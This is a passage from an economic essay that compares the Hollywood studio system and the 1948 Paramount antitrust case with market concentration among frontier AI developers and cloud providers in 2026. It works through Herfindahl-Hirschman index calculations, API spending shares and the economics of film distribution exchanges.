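# The Hollywood Studio Oligopoly as a Model for Concentration in Frontier AI

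## What is being compared, and what a usable model would have to do

The major Hollywood studios, or majors, are the few companies that finance and distribute most of the American films that reach a wide audience. In the 1930s and 1940s there were eight, and five of them also owned large theatre chains, which they had to give up after the Supreme Court ruled against all eight in an antitrust case in 1948. Frontier developers, often called labs, are the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 there are also few of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and a larger group of mostly Chinese developers follows some months behind.

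A few commentators have likened the frontier AI industry to the Hollywood studio system. If the likeness holds, it could be useful, because courts broke up the studios' integrated oligopoly and historians have had more than seventy years to argue about the results.

### The film industry to 1930

A film passes through three businesses on its way to an audience. *Economic Effects of Vertical Disintegration* (Silver, 2010) takes its definitions of them from a 1956 Senate document. The producer assembles the inputs and makes the film. The distributor licenses the film to theatres and delivers the prints. The exhibitor shows it to the public for a profit. These roles correspond to manufacturing, wholesale and retail, except that the distributor's licence is more like a lease than a sale, because the theatre may show the print only for a stated time. The distributor therefore decides which theatres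 get a film, when, and at what price.

The first attempt to control the American film industry rested on patents. In 1908 ten companies pooled theirs in the Motion Picture Patents Company, or Edison trust. The government sued it in 1912, and independent producers challenged its patent claims in court. The trust was defunct by 1918. The Cato Institute's *Internet Streaming Overcomes Paramount* emphasises that the outsiders who had beaten it were running the industry in the 1920s. Control of the technology lasted about ten years, much less time than control of distribution.

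Adolph Zukor saw the value of distribution early. His company, Famous Players, made feature films and released them through Paramount, then only a distributor, which kept 35 percent of the gross. Zukor secretly bought Paramount stock, ousted its head, W. W. Hodkinson, in June 1916, and a month later merged Paramount with Famous Players and Jesse L. Lasky's production company. Silver counts this as the first combination of an American producer with a distributor. The merger gave Zukor all the income from his films and a guaranteed buyer for them. He could also pick favourable play dates, keep films in theatres longer and charge higher rentals.

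Theatre owners responded by moving into production through the First National Exhibitors Circuit, a theatre group. Zukor in turn moved into theatres in 1919 with $10 million from the bank Kuhn, Loeb, and two years later he owned 303. The other large companies also came to combine production with theatres. Loew's and Fox started with theatres and added production, while Warner Bros. started with production and bought theatres, including the Stanley chain in 1928. That same year the Radio Corporation of America, which had sound patents to exploit, formed RKO from a small producer-distributor and the Keith-Albee-Orpheum theatres.

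By 1930 the industry had roughly the shape it kept until 1948. The Big Five (Paramount, Loew's-MGM, Warner Bros., RKO and Fox, which became 20th Century-Fox in 1935) produced, distributed and exhibited films. The Little Three had few theatres, if any. Two of them, Universal and Columbia, produced and distributed films, while United Artists mainly lent money to independent producers and released their films. All eight companies were therefore distributors. The Little Three were majors for decades without a large theatre chain, which makes it hard to explain the majors' position by theatre ownership alone.

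### The AI industry in late 2026

Training an AI model and running it have separate costs. In training, a developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, using very large amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers pay for training before the first sale, just as studios pay to shoot a film. Inference adds a cost to every sale, which has no close counterpart in film because showing a print once more costs very little.

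Other companies mostly reach frontier models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the developer's model and receive answers. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it charged $8 per million tokens sent in and $40 per million generated, compared with $10 and $50 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026). The customer never receives the model. The arrangement resembles the film licence in that the customer gets use of the product on the owner's terms while the owner keeps it.

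Which models lead depends a little on the test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon as much improved "but still overrated".

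Some developers publish their models' weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, from open-source models, whose makers also release the training data and code. The open-weight developers it lists are Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they take to reach scores that closed models had already reached, and on 3 December 2026 put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 per million tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), a quarter of the price of Fable 5.2.

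Running a model takes computing capacity even when its weights are free. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights within the month. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this could make commercial sense because organisations with their own capacity could then host the model, spreading it beyond Moonshot's data centres.

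Developers usually train their models on computing capacity rented from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, estimates that they have a combined 63 percent of the market. Many business customers also buy access to models through a cloud they already use. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer.

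### Who has made the comparison

Benn Stancil, who writes about the software business, makes the comparison most directly. In 2023 Stancil expected AI to develop like cloud computing, with a few providers so far ahead in scale that nobody could catch them. By July 2026, in *This is why we can't have nice things*, Stancil had dropped that idea. A cloud provider's advantage is its buildings, machines and power lines, which no rival can produce quickly. A model is a file, so a rival can develop one quietly and post it on the internet, as Moonshot had just done or was about to do with Kimi K3. Rivals can also spend far less by using distillation, which means training a new model with the help of an existing one. Stancil now compares a model to a big-budget film, which takes a great deal of money to make, earns a fortune for about a month, and then joins the cheap older titles, leaving the labs,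 like expensive studios, in constant need of another hit.

Some evidence suggests that AI models have a short earning life. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* found that during GPT-5's four-month run, OpenAI probably did not earn enough from it to cover research and development in the four months before launch. This evidence covers only one model from one company, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a loss-making model can pay off indirectly by attracting customers and helping to raise money for the next one.

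The comparison fits less well on the kind of risk involved. Silver draws on the economist Arthur De Vany, who found that box-office revenues have an extremely long upper tail. For large x, the probability that a film earns more than x behaves like

1 − F(x) ~ (x/k)^(−α), with 0 < α < 2,

where F(x) is the share of films that earn x or less and k is a constant of scale. An α below 2 means that the variance is infinite. A few enormous successes account for much of the total, and past takings are a poor guide to the next film's. De Vany worked mostly with films released after 1985, so the exact shape may not hold for the 1930s, but the majors of that decade did spread their bets widely: the eight of them released an average of 358 features a year. A frontier developer brings out a few large models a year and tests them before release, so it has a fair idea of how capable they are. It has less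 to fear from the public's taste than from a competitor that matches the model within three months and charges less.

Stancil's version is about makers of short-lived hits. Taken alone, it gives no reason to expect a lasting oligopoly and, if anything, suggests turnover, with a new leader after each release. But the major studios also lived on short-lived hits, and the same eight companies stayed on top for two decades, so something else must have kept them there. One possible explanation, from a comment under Stancil's essay, is that the studios that survived stopped depending on single releases and bought distribution and franchises.

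That points to a different comparison, which treats the majors as distributors that controlled access to audiences. Only this comparison bears on concentration and on what governments might do about it. The closest published statement of it is a June 2026 Semafor column, which takes its examples from telephone companies, cable and banking. In the column's terms, models are the content, and the apps and APIs that carry them to users are the pipes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want to own both. The columnist doubts this will last, because Verizon and AT&T tried owning content and gave up, and Comcast had just announced it would part with NBC. AI has no pure distributor yet, though a software company such as Microsoft or Salesforce could become one by carrying everybody's models.

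Film is an awkward precedent for that prediction. Verizon and AT&T concluded that owning both was not profitable, but the Big Five found it very profitable and separated the two because the courts required it.

### Two ways to match the roles

To say that AI resembles the studio system, one has to say who plays the distributor. There are at least two reasonable answers.

| Role in film | The lab as integrated studio | The cloud as distributor |
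|---|---|---|
| Production | Training, by the lab | Training, by the lab |
| Distribution | The lab's API and its terms of access | The cloud, which hosts models and sells access to them |
| Exhibition | The lab's own apps, outside apps, and clouds that resell its models | Apps and business software that run on the cloud |
| The independent at risk | A company whose app depends on the lab's model | A lab that owns no cloud |

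The case for seeing the lab as an integrated studio depends on where the labs are heading. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that selling inference alone will eventually yield thin margins, because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch between them. Their evidence comes from six other capital-intensive industries, including railways, electricity and aviation, but not film. They expect the labs to move into applications and services, which customers find harder to leave. OpenAI is further along, since ChatGPT has long brought in most of its revenue. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue through the API in early 2026.

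If this is the right comparison, the companies at risk are outside app makers, which buy an essential input from a company that also competes with them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models this position. It assumes a single provider, a simplification it justifies by arguing that many business customers are in practice tied to one. It also acknowledges that a provider has less reason to treat rival apps badly when there are three large providers and customers can easily switch between them.

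Integration also has benefits. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a model's developer and a company that deploys it. The merged firm no longer charges itself a licence fee, so it has more reason to invest in adapting the model to its uses. But in the paper's main case, it must keep using its own model even when a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Zukor's theatres similarly gave the producer a sure outlet but had less freedom to book a better film from another producer.

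If the cloud is the distributor, the labs look more like Zukor before 1916, when Paramount kept 35 percent of his gross. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly broke even on GPT-5 before research costs and probably made a loss after paying Microsoft's share. On this reading, the number of competing labs is a poor guide to how open the market is. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the same point without reference to film, noting that several models may be on offer while all depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or distribution platform. The film precedent also suggests that labs will acquire data centres and clouds will train models. Google already does both, and Amazon has Ergo.

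As a distributor, though, the cloud provider differs from Paramount because it supplies the machines on which the lab trains its model as well as those that later serve it. A lab whose relationship with its cloud provider broke down could lose both its means of production and its outlet.

Open weights weaken a lab that acts as its own distributor, because anyone with the file can offer the same model and the lab cannot withhold it. But they do little harm to a cloud, because open models such as Kimi K3 still need hosting, and a cloud can charge for hosting whatever its customers download.

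The choice also determines what a remedy would look like. Structural separation bars one firm from owning two given stages of supply, and the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms it might take in AI. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build). Another would keep model companies out of related AI markets. Either rule would apply to Google. The first makes sense if clouds are the distributors, but it would let OpenAI keep ChatGPT. If labs are integrated studios, the second makes sense, though it would not reduce a lab's dependence on a rival's data centres.

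### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out a full argument from Hollywood to AI policy. Put together from its parts, it would run like this:

1. Economies of scale in distribution concentrated the film industry. (Economies of scale exist where average cost falls as output rises.)
2. Frontier AI has similar economies.
3. Concentration of this kind gives a few companies power over access: who reaches the public, and on what terms.
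4. The remedy used in film, which separated distribution from theatres, would therefore work in AI.

Rising production budgets or theatre ownership could instead have driven small film companies out, although the Little Three are evidence that theatre ownership wasn't the whole explanation. Historians also disagree about whether integration was a way to suppress competition or a sensible response to the particular risks of the film business. Silver leans towards the second view. De Vany thinks the studios' unusual contracts arose because nobody knew in advance which films would sell.

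AI is similar to Hollywood only if the same mechanism is at work, so that a big distributor can add a customer or a model at a lower cost than a small one can. This may be true of labs but not clouds, or the reverse. Large costs alone prove little, because many industries with large costs have many firms.

Having only a few companies in a market does not automatically give them power over access either. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration at several layers of the AI supply chain and across them, and take this as grounds for antimonopoly law, but a few companies can still compete hard. Anthropic undercut OpenAI by 20 percent in November 2026, and Forlini describes professional users as quick to change models over price. A theatre owner in 1935 who disliked Paramount's terms could turn to seven other majors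 and very little else, while an app maker in 2026 who dislikes Anthropic's terms can turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model about three months behind. Whether this is a real difference depends on how hard it is for a business to switch once it has built its work around one supplier.

The step to the remedy is the weakest because the remedy does not follow from the premise. The courts took away the Big Five's theatres but left their national distribution organisations whole. If scale in distribution had concentrated the industry, the remedy left the cause in place. On that premise, we should expect separation to open theatres to outsiders' films but leave the number of large distributors about the same. Proposals for AI have the same problem. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) begins its blueprint for federal legislation with structural separation,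 but such a rule could make cloud providers treat outside labs more fairly without increasing the number of providers.

How much of the argument has to be true depends on what it is used for. If the model is used only to explain concentration in frontier AI, the reason there were eight majors must also be, at least in part, the reason there are so few frontier developers. The two premises about scale would be enough to support that.

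Prediction requires more, because the conditions behind the mechanism must also last. Someone writing in 1910 could have correctly explained the Edison trust's power by its patents, but a forecast that the trust would still be in charge in 1920 would have been badly wrong. A forecast drawn from the studio system should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, one might predict that the leading model will keep changing while the leading companies stay the same, or that newcomers will reach most of their customers through an incumbent's cloud or app. A new developer that built a large business through its own channels would count against the second forecast.

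A model that guides policy has to predict the effects of an intervention, and resemblance between two industries is not enough to predict them. It requires evidence of what the film remedy did, separate from the effects of television and everything else that hurt the studios after 1948. It also requires deciding which company in AI corresponds to the distributor, because a separation rule has to specify which two businesses it keeps apart.

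## How concentrated each industry is

Economists have two common measures of concentration. One is the combined share of the largest firms, for example the percentage of ticket sales that goes to the top three film distributors. It is easy to follow over time, but three equal firms can have the same combined share as a giant and two small rivals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, separates those cases. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

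HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight, so a firm with a 20 percent share adds 400 points and a firm with 2 percent adds 4. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four firms. Since 2023, the US antitrust agencies have called a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 from 2010 to 2023.

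Among film distributors in 2025, Disney had about 28 percent of the North American box office, Warner Bros. 21, Universal 20, Sony 7, Paramount 6, Lionsgate 4 and A24 3. The squares of these shares are 784, 441, 400, 49, 36, 16 and 9, which add up to 1,735. The other 11 percent went to companies too small to add much to the total. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Combining the 2025 shares of Warner Bros. and Paramount, which came under one owner in 2026, therefore adds 2 × 21 × 6 = 252 points and brings the total to 1,987.

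Box-office data support these shares, though The Numbers' *Market Share for Each Distributor in 2025* lists subsidiaries separately. Adding each one to its parent gives Disney 28.6 percent, Warner 21.5, Universal 20.6, Sony 7.0 and Paramount 6.5. The index is then about 1,826, and the merger adds about 279. Whitten's *Disney dominated the 2025 box office* uses figures from the data company Comscore and gives Disney 27.5 percent, Warner 21 and Universal 19.7. Both sources credit Disney with $2.49 billion, but Comscore puts the whole market at $9.05 billion and The Numbers at about $8.7 billion. Using Comscore's total lowers the index to about 1,690, so a 4 percent difference in total ticket sales is enough to move the market below the 1,800 line. If Warner and Paramount are combined, the index is above 1,800 with either total.

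The index also depends on which companies count as one. About six percentage points of Disney's share came from 20th Century Studios and Searchlight, which it acquired with Fox in 2019. If Fox had stayed independent and sold the same tickets, the index would be about 273 points lower, a difference about as large as that from the Warner-Paramount merger.

### The majors' share since 1939

| Year | Companies counted | Combined share of the box office |
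|---|---|---|
| 1939 | The eight majors | 95% |
| 1949 | The same eight | 96% |
| 1964 | Seven majors and Disney | about 99% |
| 1986 | Six classic majors | 64% |
| 2006 | Six groups | 89.8% |
| 2025 | Five groups | about 84% |

The 1986 dip is real but overstated, because it counts only the six classic majors (Paramount, MGM/UA, 20th Century Fox, Warner, Columbia and Universal). Disney, by then also a major, had another 10 percent, and including it brings the majors' share to 74 percent. Two recent entrants, Orion and Tri-Star, had about 6 percent each, and smaller independents shared 13 percent. The recovery by 2006 was partly due to acquisitions. The conglomerates had bought successful outsiders such as New Line and Miramax and set up their own specialty labels, so films that would have counted as independent in 1986 now counted towards a major.

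The 1939 shares also give a rough value for the index. MGM had 22 percent, RKO had 9 and the Little Three had around 7 each, which leaves 43 percent for Paramount, Warner and Fox together. However those three divided it, the index falls between about 1,330 and 1,420, which is equivalent to about seven firms of equal size and lower than in 2025. The 1939 studios together held more of the market than today's group does, but there were more of them and their shares were more even.

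By this index, the market that the government took to court in the 1930s would not count as highly concentrated under the current guidelines, which makes the index awkward to use as a test. It treats every company as a separate rival, but the government argued in part that the eight had acted together on the terms they offered theatres. The index also covers only distribution, so it leaves out the Big Five's theatres.

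For two decades, both the membership of the group and its combined share were stable. MGM had the largest share of the Big Five and RKO the smallest in both 1939 and 1949, and each studio's percentage was the same in both years. The combined share then stayed high for a long time, but the members' rankings changed. Howard Hughes bought control of RKO in 1948 and ran it badly, and the studio ceased virtually all film operations in 1957. United Artists grew from 4 percent in 1949 to 16 percent by the mid-1960s, but the failure of *Heaven's Gate* in 1980 effectively ruined it. MGM closed its distribution arm in 1973, absorbed United Artists in 1981 and was at best a minor major by 1986. Amazon bought MGM in 2022, and Amazon MGM took 1.4 percent of the 2025 box office.

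Disney took MGM's place. In 1939 it was an independent producer that relied on other companies, including RKO, to distribute its films. It set up its own distribution division in 1953, reached a 9 percent share in 1964 and ranked third by 1986. No other company grew into the top group and stayed there. Tri-Star merged with Columbia, one of its founders, and Orion went bankrupt and was sold to MGM. Paramount, Warner, Universal, Columbia and Fox are still part of the present majors, though their owners have included a telephone company, a soft-drinks company and a Japanese electronics manufacturer.

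The evidence suggests that a small group of studios has held most of the American film market for nearly ninety years. But a studio in that group in any given year, even the market leader, could not count on staying in it.

### Why the figures for AI disagree

Published measures of concentration in AI range from a market with about twenty equal competitors to one with fewer than three, mostly because the measures count different things.

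| What is counted | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Tokens used on OpenRouter, by developer | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud revenue, by provider | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Business spending on model APIs, by developer | September 2026 | about 4,070 | 2.5 |
| Models released, by country | 2026, part of the year | 5,539 | 2 |

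All of these figures except the one for spending come from the paper on supply-chain chokepoints, *Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the model market is the least concentrated part of the industry. It finds far higher concentration scores further up the supply chain, including 8,100 for the advanced packaging of chips.

The lowest figure is based on a count of releases. The sample has a broad definition of "frontier" that includes 164 models for 2025, and each model counts once regardless of how many people use it. Counting releases can be misleading, as film shows. The Numbers' chart for 2025 has about 660 titles. The five majors released about 27 percent of them and earned 84 percent of the box office, while Kino Lorber had 26 films on the chart and earned 0.02 percent. An index based on titles comes to about 300, which would make Hollywood even less concentrated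 than AI.

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Its figures reflect actual use, and no company's models accounted for as much as a fifth of that use in July 2026. But its customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, and its figures exclude purchases made directly from companies such as Anthropic. Counting tokens also gives cheap models a great deal of weight, and models from Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic.

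Their share of spending by American businesses is far smaller. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* found that open models had 19 percent of business use and 4 percent of spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the same survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of tokens would account for about 4 percent of spending, so the two shares are consistent. Chinese models take 89 percent of the spending on open models, which is less than 4 percent of all model spending.

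The cloud index covers a different business. The three largest providers have 63 percent of cloud infrastructure revenue, which includes revenue from ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. That figure gives some idea of how many companies could host a large model, but a provider could be strong in databases and weak in AI, or the reverse.

The index by country treats all American developers as one participant and all Chinese developers as another. This is useful for questions about export controls or national dependence, but it doesn't measure how much choice customers have, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other though both are American. All eight of the old majors were American too, so an index of their market by country would have been above 9,000 even if they had competed fiercely. The 2026 figure is also provisional, because it is based on only 23 models released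 up to July.

### The nearest equivalent of box-office share

Box-office share is based on what the public pays for tickets, counted under each film's distributor. The closest equivalent in AI is what customers pay for access to models, counted under the company that sells the access.

Menlo's survey comes nearest to measuring concentration in frontier AI. The polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. From the results, Menlo estimates that Anthropic received 55 percent of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Squaring these shares and adding them gives a concentration index of 4,067. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent and the index was about 2,770, so by this measure the market became much more concentrated in twelve months.

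Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution. An earlier survey by the venture capital firm a16z found that OpenAI had about 56 percent of model spending. The Decoder reports that this survey covered 100 executives at large companies and that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Each investor therefore found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Yet the two surveys show similar concentration. The executives in the a16z survey expected 53 percent of their 2026 spending to go to OpenAI and 18 percent each to Anthropic and Google, which gives an index of at least 3,457. Which company leads is open to dispute, but a customer survey that put the index below 1,800 would be surprising.

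Using API spending as the equivalent of box office assumes that the relevant market is models sold for use in other companies' software. It leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and the labs' own business applications, such as coding tools. Box-office share similarly leaves out streaming. Netflix released two films in theatres in 2025 and took 0.31 percent of ticket sales, which understates its importance to people who watch films.

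The figure is lower if the market is defined more widely. Menlo puts all business spending on deploying AI, including applications, at $176.8 billion a year. The three labs receive 69 percent of it, almost exactly the share of the 2025 box office that went to Disney, Warner and Universal. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August 2026, in a generative AI market of nearly $200 billion that includes consumers. Those two companies alone would contribute about 1,460 points to a concentration index of that market. The figure rises again in a narrower market, such as the one in The Information's headline *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, which covers only start-ups and so excludes Google.

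Estimates of the total market also differ. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Anthropic was earning about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, which is roughly a quarter of the smallest total and 0.6 percent of the largest.

The concentration figure also depends on who counts as the distributor, the question that decided how to match the roles in film and AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give OpenAI 39 percent of generative AI spending at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. If we credit spending to the seller, following the box-office practice of crediting receipts to the distributor, these three companies contribute 2,470 points.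 If we credit it to the company that made the model, OpenAI has 69 percent and the contribution rises to 4,810. The higher figure is more informative for someone worried about how many companies can build such models.

Even with 69 percent, OpenAI had to keep improving its product and cutting prices. Korinek and Vipra found that it released seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent. They describe competition at the time as close to the textbook case in which rivals with similar products bid prices down to cost. Showing market power requires evidence beyond the index, such as prices that stay high when costs fall or customers who cannot leave.

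### How long leaders last

The order of the leading companies has changed far faster in AI than it did under the studio system. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that OpenAI's share of business use fell from half at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, when Anthropic overtook it with 32 percent. Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), put OpenAI at 34 percent partway through that decline and attributed some of the loss to customers who moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model. These surveys measured use and later ones measured spending, so they do not form one series. But within the spending figures alone, Google lost more than half its share in a year, whereas RKO, which Howard Hughes helped to ruin, took most of a decade to disappear.

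Total revenue, including revenue from consumers, shows much the same pattern. Anthropic was making $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, and OpenAI was making $13 billion a year that August. By summer 2026 Anthropic was well ahead. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

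Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may not last. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported in August that OpenAI was recovering among American companies, based on data from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, according to its filing with the securities regulator (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*); a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts OpenAI at about $70 billion in late November. Anthropic's lead shrank from more than 50 percent in the summer to about 16 percent by the autumn.

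Leads of this kind are fragile partly because the products perform similarly. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra compared the top four developers on a public leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. Under its chess-style ratings, a model Δ points ahead of another has an expected chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of winning a comparison. OpenAI's model was 54 points ahead of Anthropic's, which was in fourth place, so it had only a 57.7 percent chance of winning. By then sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, which no other model had matched in September 2023.

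So far, though, most of the movement has been among companies that were already near the top. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three current leaders, were among the four developers on that 2024 list. The major film studios similarly changed positions within the same group in the 1950s and 1960s, but the AI record covers only three years, compared with nearly ninety for film.

The fourth developer on the list was xAI, whose Grok-2 had reached third place within 17 months of the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Disney took about thirty years after starting its own distribution business to become a recognised major. But xAI's market share has not matched its high leaderboard rank. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 95 percent of business spending on model APIs, and xAI and all other developers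 shared the remaining 5 percent.

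## Economies of scale in distributing films and in serving AI models

xAI has so far been much better at making good AI models than at getting them to paying customers. One common explanation for the major film studios' long dominance is that getting a film to theatres costs a large company much less than it costs a small one.

That explanation relies on economies of scale, which usually arise because some cost stays the same however much the firm sells. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in output. The output at which average cost more or less stops falling is the minimum efficient scale, and it is a better guide to concentration than the mere existence of economies of scale. If theatres want 400 films a year, the market has room for 20 efficient distributors when each needs 20 films to keep its average cost down, but only two when each needs 200.

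Economies of scale are easy to confuse with economies of scope and network effects. Economies of scope are savings from supplying different products together, as when a salesman offers a theatre a western and a musical on the same visit. Because every film is different, a sales office that handles more films gains from both scale and scope. Network effects make a product more valuable to each customer as more people use it, as with the telephone, rather than lowering the supplier's costs. Film distributors had almost no network effects, since a theatre owner in Ohio gained nothing when one in Iowa also signed with Paramount.

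### What a film distributor did

*The Sticks, the Nabes, and the Broadways* (Comiskey, 2015) divides film distribution into three jobs. Distributors negotiated rentals with theatres, which the trade called selling, moved prints from one theatre to the next, and advertised through national campaigns and press kits that theatre owners could use locally. Regional offices called exchanges did most of the selling, though headquarters did some.

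An exchange was a small business in itself. A 1939–40 directory in the trade paper *The Exhibitor* lists ten people at the New York exchange of Republic, a low-budget company: a head, a sales manager, an office manager, four salesmen with a territory each, and three bookers, who scheduled the films. Distributors generally kept separate offices even when they were neighbours. The *Year book of motion pictures* (1940) lists at least eight national distributors with their own exchanges in Kansas City, all within a few blocks of one another.

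Prints came from central laboratories. One distributor described in *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1933) supplied its exchanges from New Jersey. Some theatres paid the distributor a share of their takings, so the distributor needed to know what those takings were. Hanssen (2008) notes in *Vertical Integration During the Hollywood Studio Era* that checking whether theatres reported them honestly was costly.

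Hanssen counts 64 film distributors in 1944, of which only eleven operated nationwide: the eight majors, Republic, Monogram and PRC. The average film had about 300 prints. A black-and-white print cost $150 to $300 and a colour print $600 to $800, so a full set cost $45,000 to $90,000 in black and white and $180,000 to $240,000 in colour. Each print had about 100 bookings, and the average booking brought in less than the print had cost.

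These averages are a little hard to reconcile. At 100 bookings each, 300 prints make 30,000 bookings, but Comiskey puts the number of American theatres in the mid-1930s at around 18,000 and the average number of prints at 250. Either many theatres booked the same film twice or 100 bookings is too high for an ordinary film. Even at 70 bookings per print, showing a black-and-white film in one more theatre added only about $2 to $4 in print costs. A distributor could therefore gain from a rental of just $7.50, an example from the *Evidence study*. The same study estimates that doubling the number of theatres that took a film could easily raise net revenue 10- or 15-fold.

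### The exchange network as a shared cost

A small distributor paid about as much for a print as a large one did. But a company that wanted to cover Kansas City needed an exchange, or local rental office, there whether it had five films to rent or fifty. As a stylised example, if a national network of exchanges cost $3 million a year regardless of how many films it handled, the cost per film would be $600,000 for a company with five films a year and $60,000 for one with fifty.

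| Films released in the year | Network cost per film |
|---|---|
| 5 | $600,000 |
| 10 | $300,000 |
| 20 | $150,000 |
| 30 | $100,000 |
| 50 | $60,000 |

The $3 million figure is invented. Divided among thirty exchanges with twenty employees each, it comes to $5,000 per employee, including rent and travel, which may be too high. Twenty was about the average staff of a producer-owned exchange in a 1929 federal census. A lower total would reduce every cost in the table, but the company with five films would still pay ten times as much per film as the company with fifty.

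Fifty films a year was realistic for a major at the start of the 1940s. According to *The Hollywood Studio System, 1942–1945*, MGM released 144 films in 1940–42, or 48 a year. Warner Bros. went from 127 films in those three years to 59 in the next three. If its distribution network cost $3 million a year, that cut would have raised the distribution cost per film from about $71,000 to about $153,000. Yet all eight majors did well during the wartime boom. A distributor could evidently manage with fewer films if each one earned more, so rental income relative to the cost of the network matters more than the number of releases, which is only a rough substitute for it.

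In the table, going from five films to twenty saves $450,000 per film, but going from twenty to fifty saves only another $90,000. Costs like these would keep out very small national distributors but leave room for a fair number of medium-sized ones.

According to Conant's *The Paramount Decrees Reconsidered* (1982), MGM decided in 1973 to make about seven pictures a year instead of nineteen. An efficient national distribution network then had about twenty branches, and seven films could not pay for it. MGM could have distributed more films by financing independent producers in return for distribution rights. Paramount produced only four of the twenty pictures it distributed in 1975. But MGM was unwilling to finance independents, so it sold its branches and gave United Artists a ten-year contract to distribute its films in the United States and Canada. When MGM wanted to distribute again,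 it bought United Artists for about $380 million. The minimum number of films needed to support a national network in the 1970s was therefore probably above seven a year and no higher than the seventeen that Paramount released in 1976.

But having a national network did not make a company a major. Monogram, Republic and PRC all had one in 1944, and together they must have had less than about 5 percent of the box office, because the eight majors had the rest. Republic did not pay for all of its network directly. The *Year book* lists a local franchise holder, Nat L. Lefton, for its Cleveland exchange. Low-budget companies could reach the whole country, so the cost of exchanges was not what stopped them from competing with MGM. The obvious difference was in the films, and the economic historian Gerben Bakker also concludes that distribution scale was not the cause of concentration. The exchange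 network better explains why the other 53 distributors stayed regional.

A large slate of films also spread risk. If films' earnings varied independently and had a finite variance, the uncertainty in their average would shrink with the square root of the number of films. A company with fifty films would then face about a third as much uncertainty per film as a company with five. De Vany's finding of infinite variance weakens this argument. When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the spread of the average over n films shrinks roughly in proportion to

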